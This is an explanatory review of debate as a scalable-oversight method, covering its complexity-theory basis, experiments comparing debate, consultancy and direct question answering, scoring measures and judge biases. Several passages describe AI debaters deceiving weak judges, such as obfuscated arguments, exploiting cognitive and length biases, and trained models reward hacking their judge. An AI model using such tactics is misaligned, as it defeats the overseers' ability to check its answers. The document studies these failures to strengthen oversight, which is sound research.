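# Debate compared with direct question answering in AI oversight, and the training of judges for debate

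## What is debate, and why might it beat a judge answering alone?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor. Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who is usually less capable or less well informed, and the judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not find the right answer alone would still recognise it after two strong opponents had pointed out flaws in each other's arguments. Researchers have since asked whether judges get more answers right with a debate than without one, and whether training the judges would help.

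The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers train today's models partly on human ratings, pushing them towards the kinds of outputs that people rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma in such a document can cost millions, yet an expert must read the whole document carefully to produce a single training label. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe scalable oversight as the search for training protocols that use AI's growing abilities to help people give accurate feedback to systems that surpass them. The same protocols can also be used after training to catch a model's false statements, which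 *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) treats as a separate use.

### One question under three protocols

Irving and colleagues explain debate with a question about choosing a holiday destination, which can also illustrate the alternatives. Suppose an American without a passport leaves in ten days and must choose between Alaska and Bali.

In direct question answering, or direct QA, the judge simply answers. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge says Bali and never thinks about passports.

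In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so half the time a capable model argues as well as it can for the wrong one. A consultant assigned to defend Bali will talk about beaches, and the passport comes up only if the judge thinks to ask. Kenton and colleagues use this to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a variant, open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

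In debate, one model, Alice, argues for Alaska and another, Bob, argues for Bali. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to compare two weeks with ten days. Nobody had to list every consideration for and against each place, because each reply attacked the weakest point of the one before. In the original proposal, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign them opposite answers, and in open debate one debater chooses.

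Debate is worth using only if it beats direct QA. A debate takes the computation of two strong models and the judge's reading time, and these are wasted if the judge would have been right just as often alone. Beating consultancy isn't enough. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after hearing a consultant and 68% after hearing a debate. Debate then beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge would have done better alone. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

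### The argument from complexity theory

To explain why debate might help, Irving and colleagues use an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which problems this judge can settle with different kinds of help.

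A judge answering a question $q$ alone computes $H(q)$. This covers the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If an adviser can give the judge a piece of evidence $x$ to check, the answer is yes when some $x$ passes the check, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. This covers NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, even though a huge one may take very long to fill in. If an opponent can answer $x$ with a rebuttal $y$, the formula becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and the adviser wins if some $x$ survives every rebuttal. Each further round adds another alternation between $\exists$ and $\forall$. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial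 amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem.

The judge can get that far because the opponent narrows the dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100. If Alice says 26, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Say she correctly claims 15 up to 50, but claims 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. Bob points to the second half. Alice then has to split that range, Bob again points to the false part, and after at most seven halvings they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. She could have won only by giving the true total at the start. For a range of $2^n$ numbers the dispute takes about $n$ halvings, so the judge only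 has to do some addition and one primality test, even when the range is too large to count in full.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the judge needs to read in a protocol with two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob names one gate where she went wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer to that gate and the values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, this is at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

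A second debater can help when a computation depends on human judgement. A single adviser who only hands over a proof gets the judge to NP. If the judge can question that adviser with random challenges, a 1992 theorem shows that the judge can also reach PSPACE, as in debate. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the theorem needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. We can ask people questions, but we cannot write out how their judgement works. Once a computation uses human judgement, the single-adviser result therefore fails, while the debate result still holds. Chen and colleagues build single-adviser protocols for special cases, chiefly computations whose result would survive a small fraction of wrong human answers. They see these protocols as a reason to avoid debate, which they think demands too much: two equally able models, proper incentives,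 and one of the two telling the truth.

### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues had no language models good enough to argue in 2018, so they tested the idea on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was a small image classifier, trained beforehand on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. The two debaters saw the full picture. Each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and they took turns revealing a pixel. The judge then decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better. The debaters' moves came from a search procedure rather than trained models. To approximate optimal play, it tried out 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge.

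| Pixels revealed | Accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gains are large, even in the last column, where the honest side got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies. Commitment accounted for about two-thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half with six, which fits the theory, since a liar who must stick to one story has fewer ways to avoid being refuted. But no comparison had a single informed adviser choose all the pixels, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the contest and how much from having someone who could see the picture choose what to reveal. The debaters also had no way to misreport a pixel, whereas in a debate conducted in sentences they could make false statements.

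The judge was trained on random pixels, not on debates, but it still did better with debate. The lying debater's wins were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest one could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues did not try a judge trained on debates. They warned against training the judge and debaters together as a test of the method, because that requires someone to know the right answer during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that.

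### What has to hold

The PSPACE result applies to optimal play. Researchers hope that training by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, will bring both debaters close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues could cite no theory that guarantees this, and they describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest and, for lack of practice, forget how to expose lies. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Kenton and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees cover only debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. An experiment that only prompts existing models to debate is therefore a proxy for what the theory describes.

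Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The claim also depends on the debaters being about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports an encouraging result, that models argued more persuasively for positions in line with their prior beliefs. But the study's questions were subjective and had no correct answers, so this advantage would favor the truth only where the models' beliefs are true.

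Finally, the judge has to be reliable on the last small step. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may end on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The complexity argument implies that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but it is unknown whether people are above it. In a human study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges wrote 196 explanations for debates in which one side used an argument built to exploit a bias, and in 121 of those cases (62%) the judge chose that side. Debaters trained to win would have an incentive to find such weaknesses, a problem known as judge hacking.

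### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious theoretical objection came out of debates between people. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano describe how dishonest debaters on physics questions learned to build long arguments containing a fatal error that nobody could find, including the debaters themselves. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests prove that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without narrowing down the factors, which is computationally infeasible. Splitting the range further doesn't help, and almost every step the judge might check is correct. The judge can't distinguish this from an honest but complicated argument,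 because in both cases one side says that an error is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half was false because the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins.

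The 2023 reply, doubly-efficient debate, drops the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a human could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side then needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power, and that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In their example, a review of the research on caffeine and learning, Alice documents why she included or excluded each study, Bob disputes one exclusion, and human raters look at that study alone. Because the whole argument is written out, Bob can find any flaw by reading through it. The drawback is that Alice has to be able to write it out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach its answer through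 learned shortcuts that take few steps, while the version a human could follow is too long for any model to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the splitting but changes Bob's job. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats until a human judges the last claim, and Alice earns points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only $1/q$, so she can gain almost nothing. An honest Alice can still win if her argument is stable, meaning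 that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may flip with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. (A July 2026 revision corrected this definition after an error in the original main theorem.) If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho = 4$. A claim that rests on 50 of 99 studies is fragile because one bad study overturns it, and the protocol will reject such a claim even when it is true.

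Barnes was not fully satisfied because of that last feature. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she praised the technical work but wrote that it does not solve the examples in her original post. It had always been possible to reject every suspicious argument, but the difficulty was accepting the honest ones that are long and fragile, such as a proof in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments.

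In a newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's breakdown of her claim is too fragile, in which case she loses, or draw a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, to pursue further. If she is lying, each draw has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of landing on a false subclaim, where $\rho$ is larger for more fragile arguments. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, each splitting a claim into 99 subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. About 300 repetitions catch it 99% of the time, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. For a proof in which all 99 steps must hold, $\rho$ is 99 and the saving disappears. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol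 can do substantially better on the same problem while treating human judgement as a black box. Better rules therefore won't extend debate to fragile arguments unless theorists can assume something about how human judgement is structured.

Training may not find these equilibria. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, both copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The pair learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying information, rather than settling into honest play. This is a weak test of the theory because the model was so small and the prover received at most twenty updates, although Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

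## How is debate tested against direct question answering?

Theory can't settle whether debate would help an actual judge, so researchers run experiments. To score the judge, the experimenters need to know the right answers, but they also need a judge who doesn't know them.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to meet this requirement, known as sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. The model sits between experts who can do the task and non-experts who can't do it reliably alone. It has most of the knowledge the task needs but does not apply it dependably. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound health advice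 from GPT-3, a language model trained on a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. If doctors then judge the advice to be sound, there is some reason to trust the technique on questions that no expert can grade.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it. One group answered specialised exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about short stories of around 5,000 words, and had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each group had five people and 100 questions. Without help, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded both, because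 the design requires participants who are less capable than the model. With the model's help, the others beat the model alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Four people per task are too few to establish much about oversight in general, but the trial showed that existing datasets could support this kind of experiment.

### Building the test

Debate experiments start from a dataset with an answer key, often QuALITY. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY's science fiction stories and kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which cover reading, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images.

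The experimenters then cut each question down to two options, one right and one wrong, so that each debater had an answer to defend and a judge who guessed would score 50%. The choice of wrong answer affects the difficulty. Michael and colleagues used the one that QuALITY's annotators had most often marked as the best distractor, while Kenton and colleagues picked one at random. A judge working alone may find a random wrong answer easy to rule out, and an implausible answer is also hard to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, and that they did so less when the best distractor was used.

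Experiments also differ in what advantage the debaters have over the judge. In a hidden-evidence setting, the debaters can read the story and the judge can't, so the same model can fill every role. In a shared-evidence setting, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is less able. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate, with weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B as judges. The judge can also be human. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* adds the option of giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

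Hiding a text from the judge is the easiest way to create a gap between judge and debaters, but this gap may not resemble the one between people and a more capable AI. A debater can quote the facts that a judge without the text lacks, whereas a less capable judge may have every fact and still not follow the argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, and use only questions on which two strong models disagree and one of them is right, so that each debater defends an answer it actually gave. Because one of the models gets each question wrong, accuracy on these questions isn't comparable with accuracy on a whole dataset.

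A model that is weaker in general may not be much weaker at a particular task, so it helps to measure both models on the task itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the debater and the judge in each pair solve the problems alone. On a set of visual logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A pair tested on programming problems was much closer, at 67.7% and 59.0%.

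Finally, the experimenters run each protocol and score the verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, two copies of a model wrote arguments simultaneously for three rounds before the judge chose. This was untrained debate, but Khan and colleagues approximated the effect of training by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having a model select the most persuasive. Michael and colleagues used people in every role in their main experiment, and let the judge decide when to stop. They scored the judge by

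$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ends at 80% scores −0.32 before the penalty, and each extra round costs 0.05. Without a penalty, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and there would be no gap left to test.

### What each comparison can show

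When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, debate has to beat the score the judge gets by answering directly. If only the debaters can read the story, direct QA is little better than guessing, and debate can win just by giving the judge a few useful quotations. Experimenters therefore also run direct QA with the story, which gives a high reference score. Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge without the story, and ideally a score at least as good as that of the judge with it. Matching the judge with the story is demanding, since that judge hardly needs debaters.

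The judge's prompt also matters. Khan and colleagues recommend that experimenters who use a weaker judge compare debate with the same judge answering alone after seeing worked examples or reasoning step by step. Kenton and colleagues gave their direct-QA judges only the question and the two options. If a better prompt would have raised those judges' scores, the comparison overstates the benefit of debate.

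When the judge marks a proposed solution instead of choosing between two options, the fair comparison for debate is answer-only grading, in which the same judge marks the same solution without hearing from a critic. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge says whether it is correct. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but a judge guessing at random would mark about half of the solutions correctly, so beating the direct QA score would not show that debate helped. Elasky and colleagues come close to answer-only grading with a consultancy that stops after the proposer's opening answer.

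Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, instead of using a separate direct-QA group. They arrange for about half of the judges to start with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. This design shows both how many judges the debate corrects and how many it misleads. Suppose that 50 of 100 judges start out right, and the debate corrects 15 and misleads 5. Comparing two separate groups would show only a rise from 50% to 60%, not that five judges were misled. However, the starting accuracy depends on the mix of judges the experimenters arranged, and the same debates might do less good, or even harm, among people who mostly start out right. Judges may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

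### The trouble with consultancy

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy to isolate the value of having an opponent. They assigned the consultant's answer at random so that judges would start with no information about which answer is right, as in debate.

It also makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose the consultant defends the right answer on 50 questions and the wrong one on another 50. A judge who always believes the consultant gets 50 out of 100. A judge who believes the consultant 80% of the time, regardless of who is right, gets 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the other 50, which is again 50 out of 100. In general, if the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability $t$ whether it is right or wrong, accuracy is

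$$\tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In consultancy, a single AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, even if the judge would have scored 70% alone. To do better than chance, the judge has to find true arguments more convincing than false ones, with nobody to point out the flaws. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* therefore argues that when debate beats consultancy, this shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

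Readers can easily mistake a consultancy score for the judge's unaided score. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% when they answered alone. Quanta Magazine's report on the experiment compared the 76% with the 54%, which it attributed to "debate-free tests".

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argued that researchers should use a stronger baseline, in which the consultant chooses its side. Training rewards the model according to how convinced the judge is, and the side it chooses becomes the final answer. Even a model that wanted to deceive its supervisors would learn to choose the truth, so long as the truth was easier to argue for. Roger added that this baseline could sometimes beat debate. If true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reactions vary widely and unpredictably, the verdict in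 any one debate is close to chance, but the consultant still gets the most reward on average by always choosing the true side. A commenter objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A judge might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational, but could not accept both when they are presented together.

In the same discussion, a researcher who worked on the original consultancy experiments defended random assignment. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always deferring to it, without providing any supervision. Random assignment lowers that baseline to 50%, which makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the protocol. The researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model also picks its side.

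Kenton and colleagues simulated open consultancy without training, by keeping only the runs in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it would have given itself. On the reading tasks those answers were right 88% of the time, so a judge who always deferred to the consultant would have scored the same. A good result for open consultancy may therefore reflect the accuracy of today's models more than the judge's skill. Assigning answers at random has the opposite fault, because it penalises trust that would usually be justified. Direct QA is the more informative comparison for a judge who sees the whole question, because it needs no assumption about how often the consultant is wrong.

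### Measuring the result

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. For consultancy, experimenters average the judge's accuracy over runs with right and wrong consultants. To show how far a protocol lifts the judge towards a high reference score, Khan and colleagues use the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{protocol accuracy} - \text{low baseline}}{\text{high reference} - \text{low baseline}}$$

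The model judge scored 48% without the story, 75.6% with a debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate therefore closed $(75.6-48)/(92.5-48) = 27.6/44.5$, or about 62%, of the gap between the scores without and with the story. The reported figure on a larger sample of 400 questions was about 60%.

The percentage of a gap that debate recovers means little without the scores at both ends of the gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that debate recovered 45% of a gap in the accuracy of a trained model, rather than of a judge. They trained the model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The 45% therefore represents about two points of the trained model's accuracy, whereas the 62% represents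 nearly 28 points of the judge's. When the gap is only 4.7 points, an error of one point in a score can change the percentage recovered by about 20 points.

Accuracy can mislead when a judge marks solutions and most of them are correct. Consider two judges who each mark 100 solutions, of which 80 are right:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
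| Approves 72 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones | 84% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first judge approves every solution, which is useless as oversight, yet its accuracy is only four points below the second judge's. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which shows the difference more clearly. It is the average of two $F_1$ scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each score is the harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, of precision $P$, the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall $R$, the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identified. The second judge gives 20 "incorrect" verdicts, of which 12 are right, and catches 12 of the 20 wrong solutions, so its precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 0.6. Its $F_1$ for "correct" verdicts is 0.9, which makes the average 0.75. The first judge catches no wrong solutions, so its $F_1$ for "incorrect" verdicts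 is zero. Elasky and colleagues chose this measure partly because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use, combines the same four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong ones that the judge rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. If the judge approves everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The coefficient suits experiments that train debaters because the share of correct solutions changes as the model learns, which could raise or lower accuracy even if the judge's ability to tell right solutions from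 wrong ones stayed the same. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign that the model is exploiting its judge.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a measure of the incentive to be honest, the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

The judge gives probability $p_\top$ to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and $p_\bot$ to the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. The score is $\ln p_\top - \ln p_\bot$. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so the model gains by telling the truth. A judge who believes whatever the model says gives 1 in both cases, and the score is zero. The same judge could be over 90% accurate on easy questions in open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, because current models usually choose the right one. The score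 therefore doesn't depend on how often a consultant is assumed to lie, which is disputed. In a simultaneous debate between identical models, $p_\bot$ equals $1-p_\top$, so the score adds nothing to the judge's probability for the right answer. In a small demonstration on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, debate scored highest and consultancy scored below direct QA. The method assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves much as a dishonest one would.

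Experimenters also rate the debaters, using the Elo system from chess. A debater rated $E_1$ is expected to win a share $1/(1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400})$ of debates against one rated $E_2$, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Khan and colleagues have each pair argue both sides of every question, since some answers are easier to defend. Elo measures persuasiveness, so it can be calculated without an answer key. If there is one, experimenters can rate each debater separately for defending right and wrong answers, and the difference shows how much the truth helps. The ratings also depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspect the judges favoured models from their own family.

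### Controlling for the judge's biases

Model judges often prefer the answer in a certain position. Khan and colleagues showed judges each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped, and found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found this bias stronger in debate than in other protocols, so it can distort a comparison with direct QA. If the right answer always came first, a judge that favoured the first position would look more accurate than it was. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order and found that also running both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. Randomising is therefore probably enough, and it requires half as many judgements as running both orders.

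Model judges are also biased towards longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. In their main experiments they asked for about 100 words and rejected arguments outside 70 to 150 words. They allowed consultants up to 300, so that a lone consultant could say as much as two debaters. The bias gets worse when debaters train against the judge. In early runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics wrote longer and longer attacks until they won almost every time, and a word limit stopped this. The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

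When evidence is hidden from the judge, debaters could invent passages. Experimenters therefore use a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and best when debaters could only quote, because free argument gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. Even with the tool, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations. Many real questions have no trusted text to quote from, so results obtained with this tool may not apply to them.

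Judges may also know the answers already. QuALITY's science fiction stories are in the public domain, so models may have seen them in training. Experimenters can check for this by testing a blind judge. Khan and colleagues' blind model judge scored 48%, about chance, but their blind human judges scored 60%. The human baseline used 24 questions, separate from the 47 used to test debate, because a person who has already answered a question can't judge it afresh. Michael and colleagues instead recorded each judge's belief before the debate began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. If experimenters fine-tune the judge, they need to train the blind judge the same way, since training on the dataset may itself improve a model's guesses.

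## Does untrained debate win when the judge cannot see the evidence?

When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, the judge usually does better with untrained debate than when answering alone. But the first two experiments found no benefit from the arguments, and later ones leave it unclear how much of the gain comes from debating and how much from the debaters' quotations from the text.

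### Two early null results

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to defend answers to questions about QuALITY stories. A writer had 500 characters to argue for one answer, right or wrong, and attached one to three short passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who could also look at the story for 90 seconds, far too little time to read 5,000 words.

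The passages improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% with the story, passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a later survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

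Neither writer had seen the other's case, so the arguments might have helped judges more if they had included rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by having ten writers reply to the old arguments. Judges now had five minutes and could abstain. With only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With both rounds of argument added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the scoring gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments barely changed how often judges were wrong.

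For example, one question in the second study asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that anyone who wants captives undamaged is probably a bounty hunter. The obvious rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that.

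These null results are narrower than the titles suggest. The judges in the comparison group already had the passages the writers picked, so both experiments tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. If Parrish and colleagues had compared the one-turn debates with the story alone, they would have reported a gain of 3.7 points on the questions above.

### Skilled human debaters

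Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story and recruited more skilled debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Consultants got twice that allowance, so that each round contained the same amount of material. The researchers also excluded questions that a sentence or two from the story could settle.

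Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The study had no separate direct QA group, but most judges started close to 50%. Michael and colleagues put the highest attainable score at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer. Debate closed 80% of the gap between 50% and that maximum (34 of 42.5 points), and consultancy closed 56%.

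Consultancy failed mainly when the consultant was lying. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have supplied.

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is not very secure. Michael and colleagues began collecting data in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the pool of debaters changed in between. Their significance test also treats sessions as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. They ran partial checks on these problems. Debate's lead over an unaided judge is much larger and doesn't depend on such details.

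When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its lead over consultancy. Human judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 made poor use of the story. In debates it quoted only about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

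Debate between models failed here only in comparison with consultancy, though people often cite the result as a failure without that qualification. A judge who is right 78% of the time still does far better than guessing. The results look worse on the researchers' own scoring rule, which gives −1 to a judge who answers 50% and stops at once. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so only human debate did better than stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of those scores. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, which the logarithmic rule penalizes heavily. A judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance, for example, scores −6.6.

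### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues got a positive result with model debaters, which the earlier team had failed to do. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Like the judge, the model that picked the draft could not see the story. Their quotation checker ignored punctuation and capital letters, and debaters knew that the judge would see which quotations had failed the check.

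| Experiment | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

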